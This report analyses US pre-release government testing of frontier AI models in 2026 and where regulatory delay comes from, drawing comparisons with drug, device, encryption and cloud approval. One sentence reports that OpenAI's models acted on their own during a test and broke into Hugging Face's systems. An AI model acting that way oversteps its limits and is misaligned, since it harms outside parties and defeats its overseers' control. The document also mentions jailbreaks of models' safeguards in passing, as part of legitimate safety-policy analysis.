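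The positions of Trump's allies did not fit a simple story of revenge. Sacks, one of Anthropic's best-known critics in Trump's circle, blamed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington about Mythos, and said Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level". But Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the warning, and Axios (2026) reported on 29 June that he opposed restricting access to America's most advanced models, the policy that had hurt Anthropic.

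Anthropic reported that CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards was favourable, which also doesn't fit a campaign against the company. If politics distorted the case, it affected the decision and its timing more than the test. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

A third possibility, between honest alarm and revenge, is that officials saw the jailbreak as a chance to get more access to future models and other help with testing, which they had wanted for months. Anthropic got its models back after promising these things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that its work to address the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", which could refer to the new classifier, the promises or both. If Commerce kept Fable 5 off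 the market for even a few extra days to extract promises about other models, it distorted the model's release date, however useful the promises were.

### Government stakes in AI companies

In June Trump floated the idea that the federal government might own part of the leading AI companies, and said "pieces could be given to the American public". Such a stake would give the government a financial interest in the models that its own agencies test.

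If the government owned a stake in an AI developer, officials would have a stronger political than financial motive to favour it. Suppose the government owned 10% of one developer, and a hold on a rival's model moved $100 million of profit to that developer. The government's share would be $10 million, which equals CAISI's budget but is trivial in the federal budget. A president who had given Americans shares in a company, however, would not want to announce that its new model was unsafe, especially before an election.

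If the government held equal stakes in every leading developer, it would have no financial reason to favour one over another. But it would still have an interest in seeing all their models released early, and in keeping out newcomers in which it owned nothing. Developers might also have to give the government a stake to get a quick review. The Center for American Progress raises a related worry that a president might hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested, but it doesn't identify an instance.

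Even when the government owns no stake in a developer, the timing of officials' decisions can be worth a great deal to investors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were exploring stock-market listings when the government restricted their models. A two-week hold shortly before a share sale could cost a company much more than two weeks of revenue, which gives it a reason to accept demands it would otherwise resist.

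### OpenAI as a comparison

The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch in June, even though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon explains the Fable 5 order. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also spoke to Lutnick two days before the GPT-5.6 launch.

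Altman wrote that day that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The 13 days of restricted access therefore probably delayed a major product from a friendly company, and were not simply part of OpenAI's own cautious schedule. Officials were evidently concerned about hacking even when they did not dislike the developer, and that concern is enough to explain their close scrutiny of Fable 5 without a grudge.

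The comparison can't establish that officials treated the two companies equally. Anthropic received an order that took a product away from its customers, while OpenAI received a request to limit a launch. Circumstances may explain some of this difference, because officials can ask a company to postpone a launch but may need legal force to recall a product quickly. It would help to know whether anyone asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before Commerce sent the order, because a refusal would make the order look much less hostile.

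The models also differed. Anthropic's was better at hacking, by the company's own account, but GPT-5.6 had more doubtful safeguards, so risk alone could justify stricter treatment of either. The OpenAI decision came two weeks after the Anthropic one, when critics were already accusing the administration of singling out Anthropic, so officials may have restricted OpenAI partly to look even-handed. The June cases are good evidence that the administration does not restrict only its enemies. But with two companies, two models and no published standard, it is hard to tell from them whether it restricts its enemies more severely.

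## Where regulatory delay comes from, as seen in drugs, medical devices and encryption products

Even impartial officials can take a long time over a review. The two holds of June 2026 are too few to show where delays usually occur, but regulators have decades of experience with drugs, medical devices and encryption products. All three regimes are stricter than the testing of frontier models. The FDA must approve a new drug or high-risk device before anyone can sell it in the United States, and federal agencies may buy encryption products only after the government has validated them. But almost all product reviews go through much the same steps, and a regime can be slow at one step and quick at the rest.

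### Five parts of a delay

The time a product spends under review divides into five parts:

1. Preparation, in which the developer finds out what the reviewers want and puts the evidence together.
2. The queue, in which the product waits for someone to start on it.
3. Testing.
4. Repairs, in which the developer fixes what the tests found and the testers check the fixes.
5. The decision, in which officials judge the results and say yes, no or not yet.

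These parts can overlap, and if a repair fails, the product needs more testing. Preparation doesn't add to time to market if the developer finishes it before the product is ready.

Levy forecast that centralised testing would streamline the path to market. This is most plausible for preparation, since developers would need only one set of evidence for one office. The greatest risk of delay from centralisation is in the queue, because every developer must wait for the same office. The length of testing depends mostly on how much evidence the office requires, and the length of repairs on how serious the flaws are. One official with clear authority should decide faster than a committee, but if that official hesitates, every developer is delayed.

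Waits also grow faster than people expect as a testing team gets busier. Suppose a team tests one product at a time, products arrive at random, and a test takes 10 days on average but varies a lot. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait before testing starts is 10 × b ÷ (1 − b) days, where b is the share of the time that the team is busy. The average wait is 10 days if the team is busy half the time, 40 days at 80%, and 90 days at 90%.

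If the team that was busy 80% of the time loses a sixth of its speed, each test takes 12 days instead of 10, the team is busy 96% of the time, and the average wait rises from 40 days to 288. Merging several teams into one centre shortens the wait if the centre keeps all their staff, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. Depending on its staffing, a central tester could therefore have a shorter queue than several separate testers or a far longer one.

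Frontier developers release too few models for random arrivals to describe the timing well, but their releases do bunch together, as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 did in November.

### Drugs: faster decisions and their cost

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying the FDA fees, which it used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by set dates. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To...* By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

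Companies run the clinical trials themselves before they apply, so those 14 months were cut from the queue, the review, the repairs and the decision. Extra reviewers would mainly have shortened the queue and the review, while the deadlines pushed officials to decide. The FDA got the reviewers and the deadlines at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall in the average how much each contributed. Other changes in the 1990s may also have helped.

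The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that FDA approvals bunched just before the review deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once patients were taking them. FDA staff disputed the data. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, still reports the result as a potential link between deadlines and the quality of decisions.

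One explanation is that reviewers were rushed. Another is that difficult drugs take all the available time, so those approved at the last minute would have been riskier under any timetable. A later deadline would have prevented some of the harm if reviewers were rushed, but might have changed little if the drugs were riskier anyway. Both probably played a part, since an approaching deadline would matter most to reviewers who still had doubts.

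Setting a deadline doesn't give an agency the staff to meet it. If a review needs 40 days of work and the limit is 30, officials can skip some of the work, turn the product down or miss the deadline. No law forces the FDA to meet its dates, and a drug doesn't go on sale because the agency is late. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model once CAISI missed its deadline would therefore be stricter on the government than the drug system is. An official with doubts about a model could also let the deadline pass to avoid signing an approval, and the public would then get the model before its testing was finished.

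CAISI would benefit more from copying the fees than from copying the deadlines. Its five developers could double the centre's $10 million budget by paying $2 million each, a small sum compared with their spending on training. But a centre that relies on developers' fees has one more reason to please them.

### Medical devices: what the extra months bought

Medical devices offer a more direct test of centralisation, because for years the United States and Europe reviewed the same products in different ways. The FDA reviews high-risk devices itself, while in Europe a manufacturer pays a "notified body", a private company that a member state has authorised to certify devices. There were more than 70 of these. Manufacturers could choose any that covered their type of product, and a certificate from one let them sell throughout the European Union.

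In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the two systems using coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Their data cover monthly prices and purchases at 372 American and 416 European hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

| Stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products on the market | 11 | 39 |
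| Average number of manufacturers | 4 | 21 |
| Products with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials (median total) | 1,313 | 280 |
| Length of those trials (median total) | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached Europe 10 months earlier on average. For the more advanced stents, which release a drug to stop scar tissue from forming, the gap was 17 months. Four in five of the stent models sold in Europe never reached the United States, though these made up less than a quarter of the stents that European doctors used.

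Europe's speed probably owed more to the lower standard its private certifiers applied than to competition among them. They checked that a stent was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also wanted proof that it was effective, which usually took a large randomised trial. The typical trial in either region followed patients for 12 months, and American trials took longer mostly because they had to recruit more patients. This added about nine months, close to the whole average gap. A central agency that required a 280-patient trial might have been nearly as fast as Europe's certifiers.

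Researchers could check whether the additional evidence was worth having because European doctors could buy both stents that were going through American trials and stents that were not. Doctors were about equally uncertain about the two groups when they reached Europe, although the stents chosen for American trials were somewhat better on average. Over the following months, use of the stents in American trials increased and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors were learning from the trials. They also found that doctors learned practically nothing about a stent's quality from its everyday use, since nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

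They then estimated how much testing would most benefit buyers and manufacturers combined. The best trials in their model were at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which made American policy statistically indistinguishable from the best one. More testing would have raised the European total by 3% to 7%. Europe also benefited from American testing, and European welfare would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had cut its testing to the European level.

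This is good evidence that a long delay can be worthwhile, but both regions screened out unsafe stents, so the study can't be used to value basic safety checks. Grennan and Town did not examine whether stricter rules discouraged companies from inventing devices. Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how fast the product changes. At the early-2026 pace of a new frontier model every 49 days from a leading developer, about ten new models would come out during a 16-month test.

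The extra months were useful because the results reached the doctors who chose the stents. American customers can't learn from CAISI's tests in the same way while its reviews stay unpublished. They can learn from the results that Britain's AISI publishes, much as European doctors learned from American trials. An unpublished test can still lead a developer to make its model safer, but it does little to help a hospital choose between two models.

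Better monitoring after sale could replace some of the testing before it. In the most favourable case that Grennan and Town modelled, where hospitals learned as much from ordinary use as from trials and at no extra cost, welfare rose by 15% to 18%. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that after the FDA relaxed its review of some types of device, companies produced more and better technology, especially the smaller and less experienced ones, and severe adverse events did not increase. These events fell for mature technologies, which Rogers attributes to product standards and legal liability taking over from review. Frontier AI is not a mature technology and has few such standards, so the findings support lighter testing more for routine updates than for a model with new hacking abilities.

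### The penalty for going first

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in FDA approval than the devices that followed it. Those figures imply about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, which fits with their having less money to survive the wait. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that the first mover had an advantage in approval.

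Pioneers' approval times had little to do with how novel their technology was, and fell considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software as a Medical Device*, which applies Stern's analysis to European rules, distinguishes uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can remove much of the uncertainty about applications by writing down what it wants, but only research can remove uncertainty about how a product works.

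This finding is the most relevant in the device literature to Levy's forecast. It suggests that a central office saves time by publishing its requirements, and may save very little if it keeps them to itself. Both kinds of uncertainty were present in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 was the pioneer. By Stern's account, the next developers should have had an easier time if officials wrote down what they had learned. The August framework may have helped the companies that attended the briefing, but a new company preparing its first frontier model can't read it.

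### Europe's stricter device rules

Grennan and Town's comparison describes a European system that has since been replaced. In April 2017 the European Union adopted a stricter device law, the Medical Device Regulation, which requires more evidence on high-risk devices before and after they go on sale. The private certifiers had to requalify under it, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they were already selling. Lawmakers later had to extend the transition period.

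Manufacturers soon complained that the new rules were delaying products and discouraging innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on Europe's device rules, reports that for several years the evidence about innovation came largely from the manufacturers themselves. It also describes a 2026 economic model that gives their claim firmer support. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so each month of assessment is a month less of protected sales. In Europe, medicines can regain some of this time through an extension of their protection, but devices can't. In the model, a three-year extension for the highest-risk devices increases companies' work on products for Europe by about 13%. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions.

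Frontier models lose their commercial lead much faster than devices lose their patents, so the same mechanism should affect them more strongly. The European experience also weakens the case for simply preferring private testers, because Europe kept its competing certifiers and still had delays. The delays arose because Europe required more evidence and made the certifiers requalify at the same time that manufacturers needed new certificates.

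### Encryption products: many laboratories, one small office

The closest American comparison to frontier-model testing is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which CAISI's parent institute, NIST, has run with its Canadian partner since 1995. The program validates modules, the parts of products that do the encrypting, such as a chip in a hard drive or a code library in an operating system. Federal agencies can buy only validated modules, and many private companies and foreign governments also require them.

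The programme divides the work between private laboratories and the government, as NIST's *Modules In Process* describes. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against the federal standard, now FIPS 140-3, and sends a report to the programme's office. The office quickly checks for problems, then assigns reviewers when they are available. The reviewers send the laboratory comments on the report, and the laboratory may have to run further tests or rewrite documents. After a final check, the office issues a certificate.

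Several laboratories can test in parallel, so testing capacity can grow with demand, but every report then goes to the same small office. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, gave a best estimate of about 15 staff for that office. The programme had 236 modules in process that September and issued seven validations in August and September.

Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, from a consultancy that helps vendors through the process, reports government waiting times for modules under the newer standard of 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. NIST acknowledges that testing and validation took up to two years, and blames limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documentation. Vendors of encryption software now issue new versions within weeks or months, so a certificate could arrive long after the vendor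 had replaced the version it covered.

Records of individual modules show more precisely where the time went. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that archives NIST's public lists, follows one Intel module from June 2025 to May 2026. The site also has the record of an Amazon module that started two weeks earlier and took about a month longer.

| Stage, in days | Part of the delay | Intel module | Amazon module |
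|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | Queue | 250 | 329 |
| Government review | Testing | 50 | 25 |
| Laboratory answers comments | Repairs | 40 | 9 |
| Government checks the answers | Repairs | 1 | 14 |
| Total after the laboratory's report | | 341 | 377 |

The Intel module spent 73% of its total time in the queue, and the Amazon module spent 87%. Reviewing the Amazon module twice as fast would have saved the vendor less than two weeks. Two modules aren't a representative sample, but their total times are close to the 348-day average that CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported for the 30 most recent validations in January 2026.

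NIST first tried to shorten the queue in June 2024, when it began issuing interim certificates after a lighter review. These were valid for two years instead of the usual five, and a vendor could get the other three years by passing a full review later, according to terms posted by HCAI, a California health agency. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), from the testing laboratory atsec, reported that the queue was much improved but that the certificates gave less assurance. A year later, Lawlor thought the 2024 measures had not significantly reduced the timelines. Because vendors who wanted the full term would need a second review, the change also moved some of the work to a later date.

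The second reform is automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that accepts test evidence in a standard form instead of long documents that a computer can't search. The software identifies which evidence each type of module needs and alerts the laboratory immediately if any is missing. NIST began adding the system to its live programme in 2026. The system should help with two of the causes of delay that NIST named, incomplete and ambiguous submissions. It helps less with the third, because people still have to judge the evidence.

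By January NIST had cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and it hoped eventually to validate modules within days. David Hawes, who manages the programme, told CyberScoop that this progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff. The NIST laboratory that includes the programme had lost about 89 people in a year.

The list has since shrunk, from 244 modules on 24 July (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*, 2026). Some of the July modules may have come from vendors hurrying to replace certificates under the older standard, which were all due to expire on 22 September.

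By the end of November, the wait for a reviewer was no longer the main problem. Of the 172 modules NIST gave details of, only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Four had been waiting since 2025, but the other nine had joined that stage within the previous five weeks. Another 69 were under review, one of them since July, and 65 were back with the laboratories for corrections. Vendors can still wait a long time. SafeLogic's new module went to the government on 19 May, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected validation before the end of the year. After 195 days, the module was still in the comment stage.

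If Congress let private laboratories test frontier models and left CAISI to approve their reports, it would copy this arrangement. That could work well with enough reviewers and a clear format for reports. Without them, extra laboratories would only add to the backlog of reports awaiting CAISI's approval. Encryption vendors can sell to other customers while they wait, whereas a hold on a frontier model can keep it from nearly everyone.

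### Where the comparison with AI fails

Carpenter, who studied the drug deadlines, has also examined with Ezell whether drug-style regulation would suit AI (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires some minimum of experiments and licenses a product at least partly on the results. They conclude that copying it directly would suit frontier AI badly. A regulator would struggle to define the product, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms, and the risks can spread beyond its users. Responsibility is also divided among the many companies that build, adapt and run a model.

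Unlike a stent, which stays the same after approval, an AI model can keep its name while its developer changes its safeguards, connects it to new tools or trains it further. A regulator would have to decide whether Fable 5 with its new classifier was a new product needing a new test, a repair to the old product, or neither.

Manufacturers of some lower-risk devices can often get FDA clearance within months, typically without a large clinical trial, by showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A similar shortcut for AI models would help with small updates, but it would need to include a quick test. While engineers can predict fairly well what a slightly thinner stent will do, a developer may not know how much better a new model is at hacking until someone tests it.

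AI tests are also immature. In a stent trial, doctors count deaths, heart attacks and repeat operations, which are the harms patients care about. In a cyber evaluation, testers count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody knows how to convert that figure into an expected number of real attacks. Repeating the test a thousand times would make the figure more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better evaluation methods and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation will eventually overcome some of these problems.

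*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, is more optimistic but also concludes that the government isn't ready. It recommends several preparatory steps, three of them urgent, before regulators apply such a system to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Regulators can evidently approve software with one defined job, such as reading a scan, but that is much easier than approving a model that will attempt almost any task.

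The hardest problem for any check before sale is that harm can occur before then. A drug in storage harms nobody, and American law controls the trials in which people first take it. An AI model, by contrast, can cause harm before release if a thief steals it, its developer misuses it internally, or it acts on its own during a test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Officials could respond by starting their review during training, which would also delay release less than starting it afterwards.

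AI models should be much quicker to test than medical devices. Recruiting patients caused most of the extra delay in American stent trials, and AI evaluators have no patients to recruit or follow for a year. They can run many copies of a model at once and repeat an automated test overnight. With enough computers and staff, the testing itself should rarely delay a release. The remaining delay would come from waiting for testing to start, fixing the problems it finds, and deciding whether to approve the release.

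### The five parts of GPT-5.6's delay

The 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited launch on 26 June and its general release on 9 July can be only partly broken down from the public record.

| Part | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month before the limited launch | Whether OpenAI knew what they would want |
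| Queue | Nothing suggests that OpenAI was waiting for testers | When CAISI received the final version and when it started work |
| Testing | CAISI ran further tests during the limited launch | How long they took and what they found |
| Repairs | OpenAI fixed flaws that British and private testers had reported | Whether CAISI asked for any fixes |
| Decision | OpenAI announced the general release late on 7 July | When officials were satisfied, and by what standard |

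The last two days were probably not a government delay, since OpenAI had already announced the release and was widening access. That leaves 11 days. If CAISI was testing for all 11, more staff or computing power might have shortened the hold. If it finished in four days, OpenAI spent up to a week making repairs or waiting for officials to decide. More testers would not have shortened the wait for officials, but a published standard might have.

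The delay in June looks somewhat more likely to have come from the lack of an agreed standard for release than from a shortage of staff, because officials had already had access to the model for a month. The encryption programme, by contrast, had written standards but too few people to apply them. More money for CAISI would help much more with a staff shortage than with a missing standard.

Four dates would largely show where the delay arose: when CAISI received the final version, when it began testing, when it reported, and when officials dropped their objection to a general release. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how to misuse the model. With the agreement of the vendor and its laboratory, NIST already posts the current stage of most encryption modules under review and the date each module reached that stage.

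## Whether a federal test replaces other checks or adds to them

A developer launching a frontier model in late 2026 faces checks from states, foreign governments and customers as well as the federal government. How much time a federal test saves depends on which of the other checks it can replace and whether the rest can run at the same time.

### Three checks in sequence, in parallel, or merged into one

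Suppose the American government, the British government and a large customer each want 20 days to check a finished model. The checks take 60 days in total if they run one after another, and 20 if they run in parallel. If the other two accept the American result instead of running their own checks, the total is also 20 days.

Accepting one result therefore saves no time over parallel testing when everything goes to plan. It avoids duplicated work, however, and lowers the risk of delay, because any one of three parallel checks can hold up the launch. If each check has an independent 20% chance of running 10 days late, the chance of a 10-day delay is 20% with one check and about 49% (1 − 0.8³) with three.

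| Arrangement | Days if all are on time | Average days with overruns |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks in sequence | 60 | 66 |
| Three checks in parallel | 20 | 25 |
| One check that all accept | 20 | 22 |

Testing in parallel accounts for most of the time saved. The developer only has to be free to give the model to all three testers at once, and the testers don't have to accept each other's results. Acceptance matters more if one tester finds a flaw, because the developer then changes the model or its safeguards and the other two may want to repeat their tests.

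### The other checks on a new model

| Check | Does it require a wait before release? | Does a US federal test satisfy any of it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | No, but the developer must publish a report by release | No, though the developer can cite the test in its report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No approval needed, but documents are due around release | Perhaps, as evidence of outside evaluation |
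| Testing by Britain's AISI | No; it is voluntary | No |
| US export controls | Not normally, but Commerce can impose one | No |
| Customers' own reviews | No, but they delay that customer's purchase | Only if the customer chooses to rely on it |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The report has to cover the role of outside evaluators, so a developer could mention a CAISI test there but would still have to write the rest. New York's law has similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither state makes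 a developer wait for an official's approval.

Developers can also combine much of this work with their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, presents risk evaluations done under both its scaling policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to comply with the California law. If Anthropic would have run those tests anyway, the law added some writing and legal review but probably delayed the release by few days, if any.

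The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. They don't have to wait for the office to approve the report. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of most new models. A CAISI test might count towards this if the developer could show the office what CAISI had done.

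Export controls are the least predictable check. Government testing before launch did not protect Fable 5 from them, even though the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the officials who enforce export controls. A developer can't predict much from its model's capabilities either. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, yet Anthropic received an export-control order and OpenAI received a request.

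Customers can reject a model for reasons that no test covers. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use, which a good CAISI result would not have settled. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

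The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. Under this plan, a developer that wanted government customers would have faced two federal safety tests unless officials accepted one result for both. The testing section of Trump's June order does not include the Pentagon requirement.

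### The request to test in America first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Politico report that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

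Suppose the American agencies use their full 30 days and AISI needs 20. If both start together, the developer has both sets of results on day 30. If AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish, it reports on day 50. A developer that had planned to launch on day 30 must wait another 20 days or launch without the British results. Because British testing is voluntary and delay costs money, most companies would be tempted to drop the British test.

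*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of a model's pre-release evaluation. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to extend access at home and abroad. AISI's exclusion became public about two weeks before the White House request did, so the company may have been following an earlier private request. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

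AISI could presumably still test Fable 5.1, the public version, but only after its launch and with its safeguards on.

It is less clear what OpenAI did. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to the new models, but neither company had confirmed this. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company is known to have postponed a launch so that both governments could test a model, which suggests that the request reduced AISI's access more than it delayed developers.

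That loss could matter for safety, since AISI had repeatedly jailbroken GPT-5.6 and still published results, which CAISI did not. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. If an American test replaces a British one, there are fewer checks, but the remaining tester may miss what the other would have found.

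The administration had a reasonable security argument. A model that is very good at hacking might expose flaws in American government networks, and officials would want to fix them before other governments had the model. Each extra organisation with access is also another place someone could steal it from. This argument supports a short head start for a model with new hacking abilities, but it is a weaker reason to hold back every new model. A senior official nevertheless defended the request as a general policy, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

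The earlier record makes that claim doubtful. British and American testers both attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and OpenAI published British test results alongside GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. American officials may have finished first each time, but the companies mention no such rule in their accounts.

*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October report in The Telegraph that the administration had reversed the request. By then the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Developers can now run the two tests in parallel again. But the administration has published no rule on sharing models with foreign governments, so it could make the same request before the next launch, and developers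 have to allow for that in their schedules.

### Whether preemption would save time

Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws explicitly in a statute, and courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones. A president can't preempt state laws by executive order alone, so Trump used less direct methods in his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

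In his order, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also directed officials to seek action from the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission that might override some state rules. The order itself did not suspend any state law, but it directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except in certain areas, including child safety and states' own use of AI.

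Since neither the California nor the New York law imposes a wait, preempting them would mostly save paperwork. Suppose ten states each required a separate report on every new model, and each report took five employees a week at $5,000 per person. The reports would cost $250,000 per model. If the employees wrote them while others tested the model, preemption would save that money but no time. If a hold costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, one day's delay costs 40 times as much as all ten reports. Developers would therefore lose if Congress removed the state reports but added even one day of federal review.

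Preemption could also save the time lawyers may need to approve the final wording of a state report after testing ends, when nothing else is holding up the launch. It would prevent a state from later imposing stricter rules, such as a waiting period or a licence. Ten states with separate 20-day reviews could delay a release by up to 200 days if they insisted on reviewing a model one after another. Preemption would therefore save time mostly by blocking laws that states have not passed.

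California's Office of Emergency Services may already accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of the state's own, provided it is about as strict or stricter. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the task force turns this into a suitable written standard, California could accept it and developers could file one report instead of two. This would reduce paperwork after an incident but would not bring a launch forward.

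### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the closest American precedent for the single-approval idea. The government created it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. On the traditional route, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it and hires an independent assessor to examine the service's security. The agency authorises the service, FedRAMP reviews the file, and other agencies can then reuse the assessment.

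The programme was slow for most of its history. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024, when nearly 90 services were waiting for authorisation and it planned to complete only 50 in the year. It had authorised just over 350 services in 13 years. The reforms of 2025 quickly sped up the process.

| Measure | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
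| Final authorisation | Over a year, at times nearly two | Under 30 days for the final review |
| Whole process for a new service | Two to three years, if it found a sponsor | No comparable figure |
| New authorisations in a fiscal year | 49 in 2024 | 144 in 2025 |

The 2024 count comes from FedScoop. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, put the average for the new authorisations slightly higher, at about five weeks, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

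Only 13 of the year's 144 authorisations came through FedRAMP 20x, the new route using automated checks that GSA linked to the improvement. The other 131 came through the traditional route, where FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowed the final review. Reviewers checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove all the risk themselves. A central AI tester could save time in the same way by leaving more of the judgement to customers, but customers would need to see its findings.

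The 30-day figure also leaves out most of a provider's work, because FedRAMP (2025) counted from submission to authorisation, after the provider had prepared its evidence. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, gives an idea of preparation costs. Two small providers spent between $367,000 and $3 million updating their systems, and most agencies that reported their own costs put them between $69,000 and $400,000.

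Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies GAO examined had trouble finding authorised services. Eleven of the agencies had been unable to buy a service, or had bought it much later, because the vendor couldn't or wouldn't go through FedRAMP. The housing department began buying from an authorised vendor, but had to start again when the vendor gave up its authorisation because of the cost. Some of these complaints probably describe the old system, since GAO was collecting evidence by March 2025. However, faster final reviews don't help when a vendor never applies.

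Agencies accept each other's security assessments much more readily than each other's decisions. Under rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, every agency must complete its own authorisation before using a certified service. The agency may not demand extra security material unless its head, or someone acting for the head, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. An agency adopting a certified service can therefore skip most of the investigation, but it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data. An agency that sponsors a service has more freedom to request further assessment. Where its expectations conflict with the programme's, FedRAMP tells providers to meet both.

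Agencies issued 350 new authorisations in fiscal 2025 by reusing earlier assessments. Roughly 500 services were approved by the end of that year, so new reuses averaged about 0.7 per service, though popular services presumably accounted for many of them. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, although the White House budget office required it.

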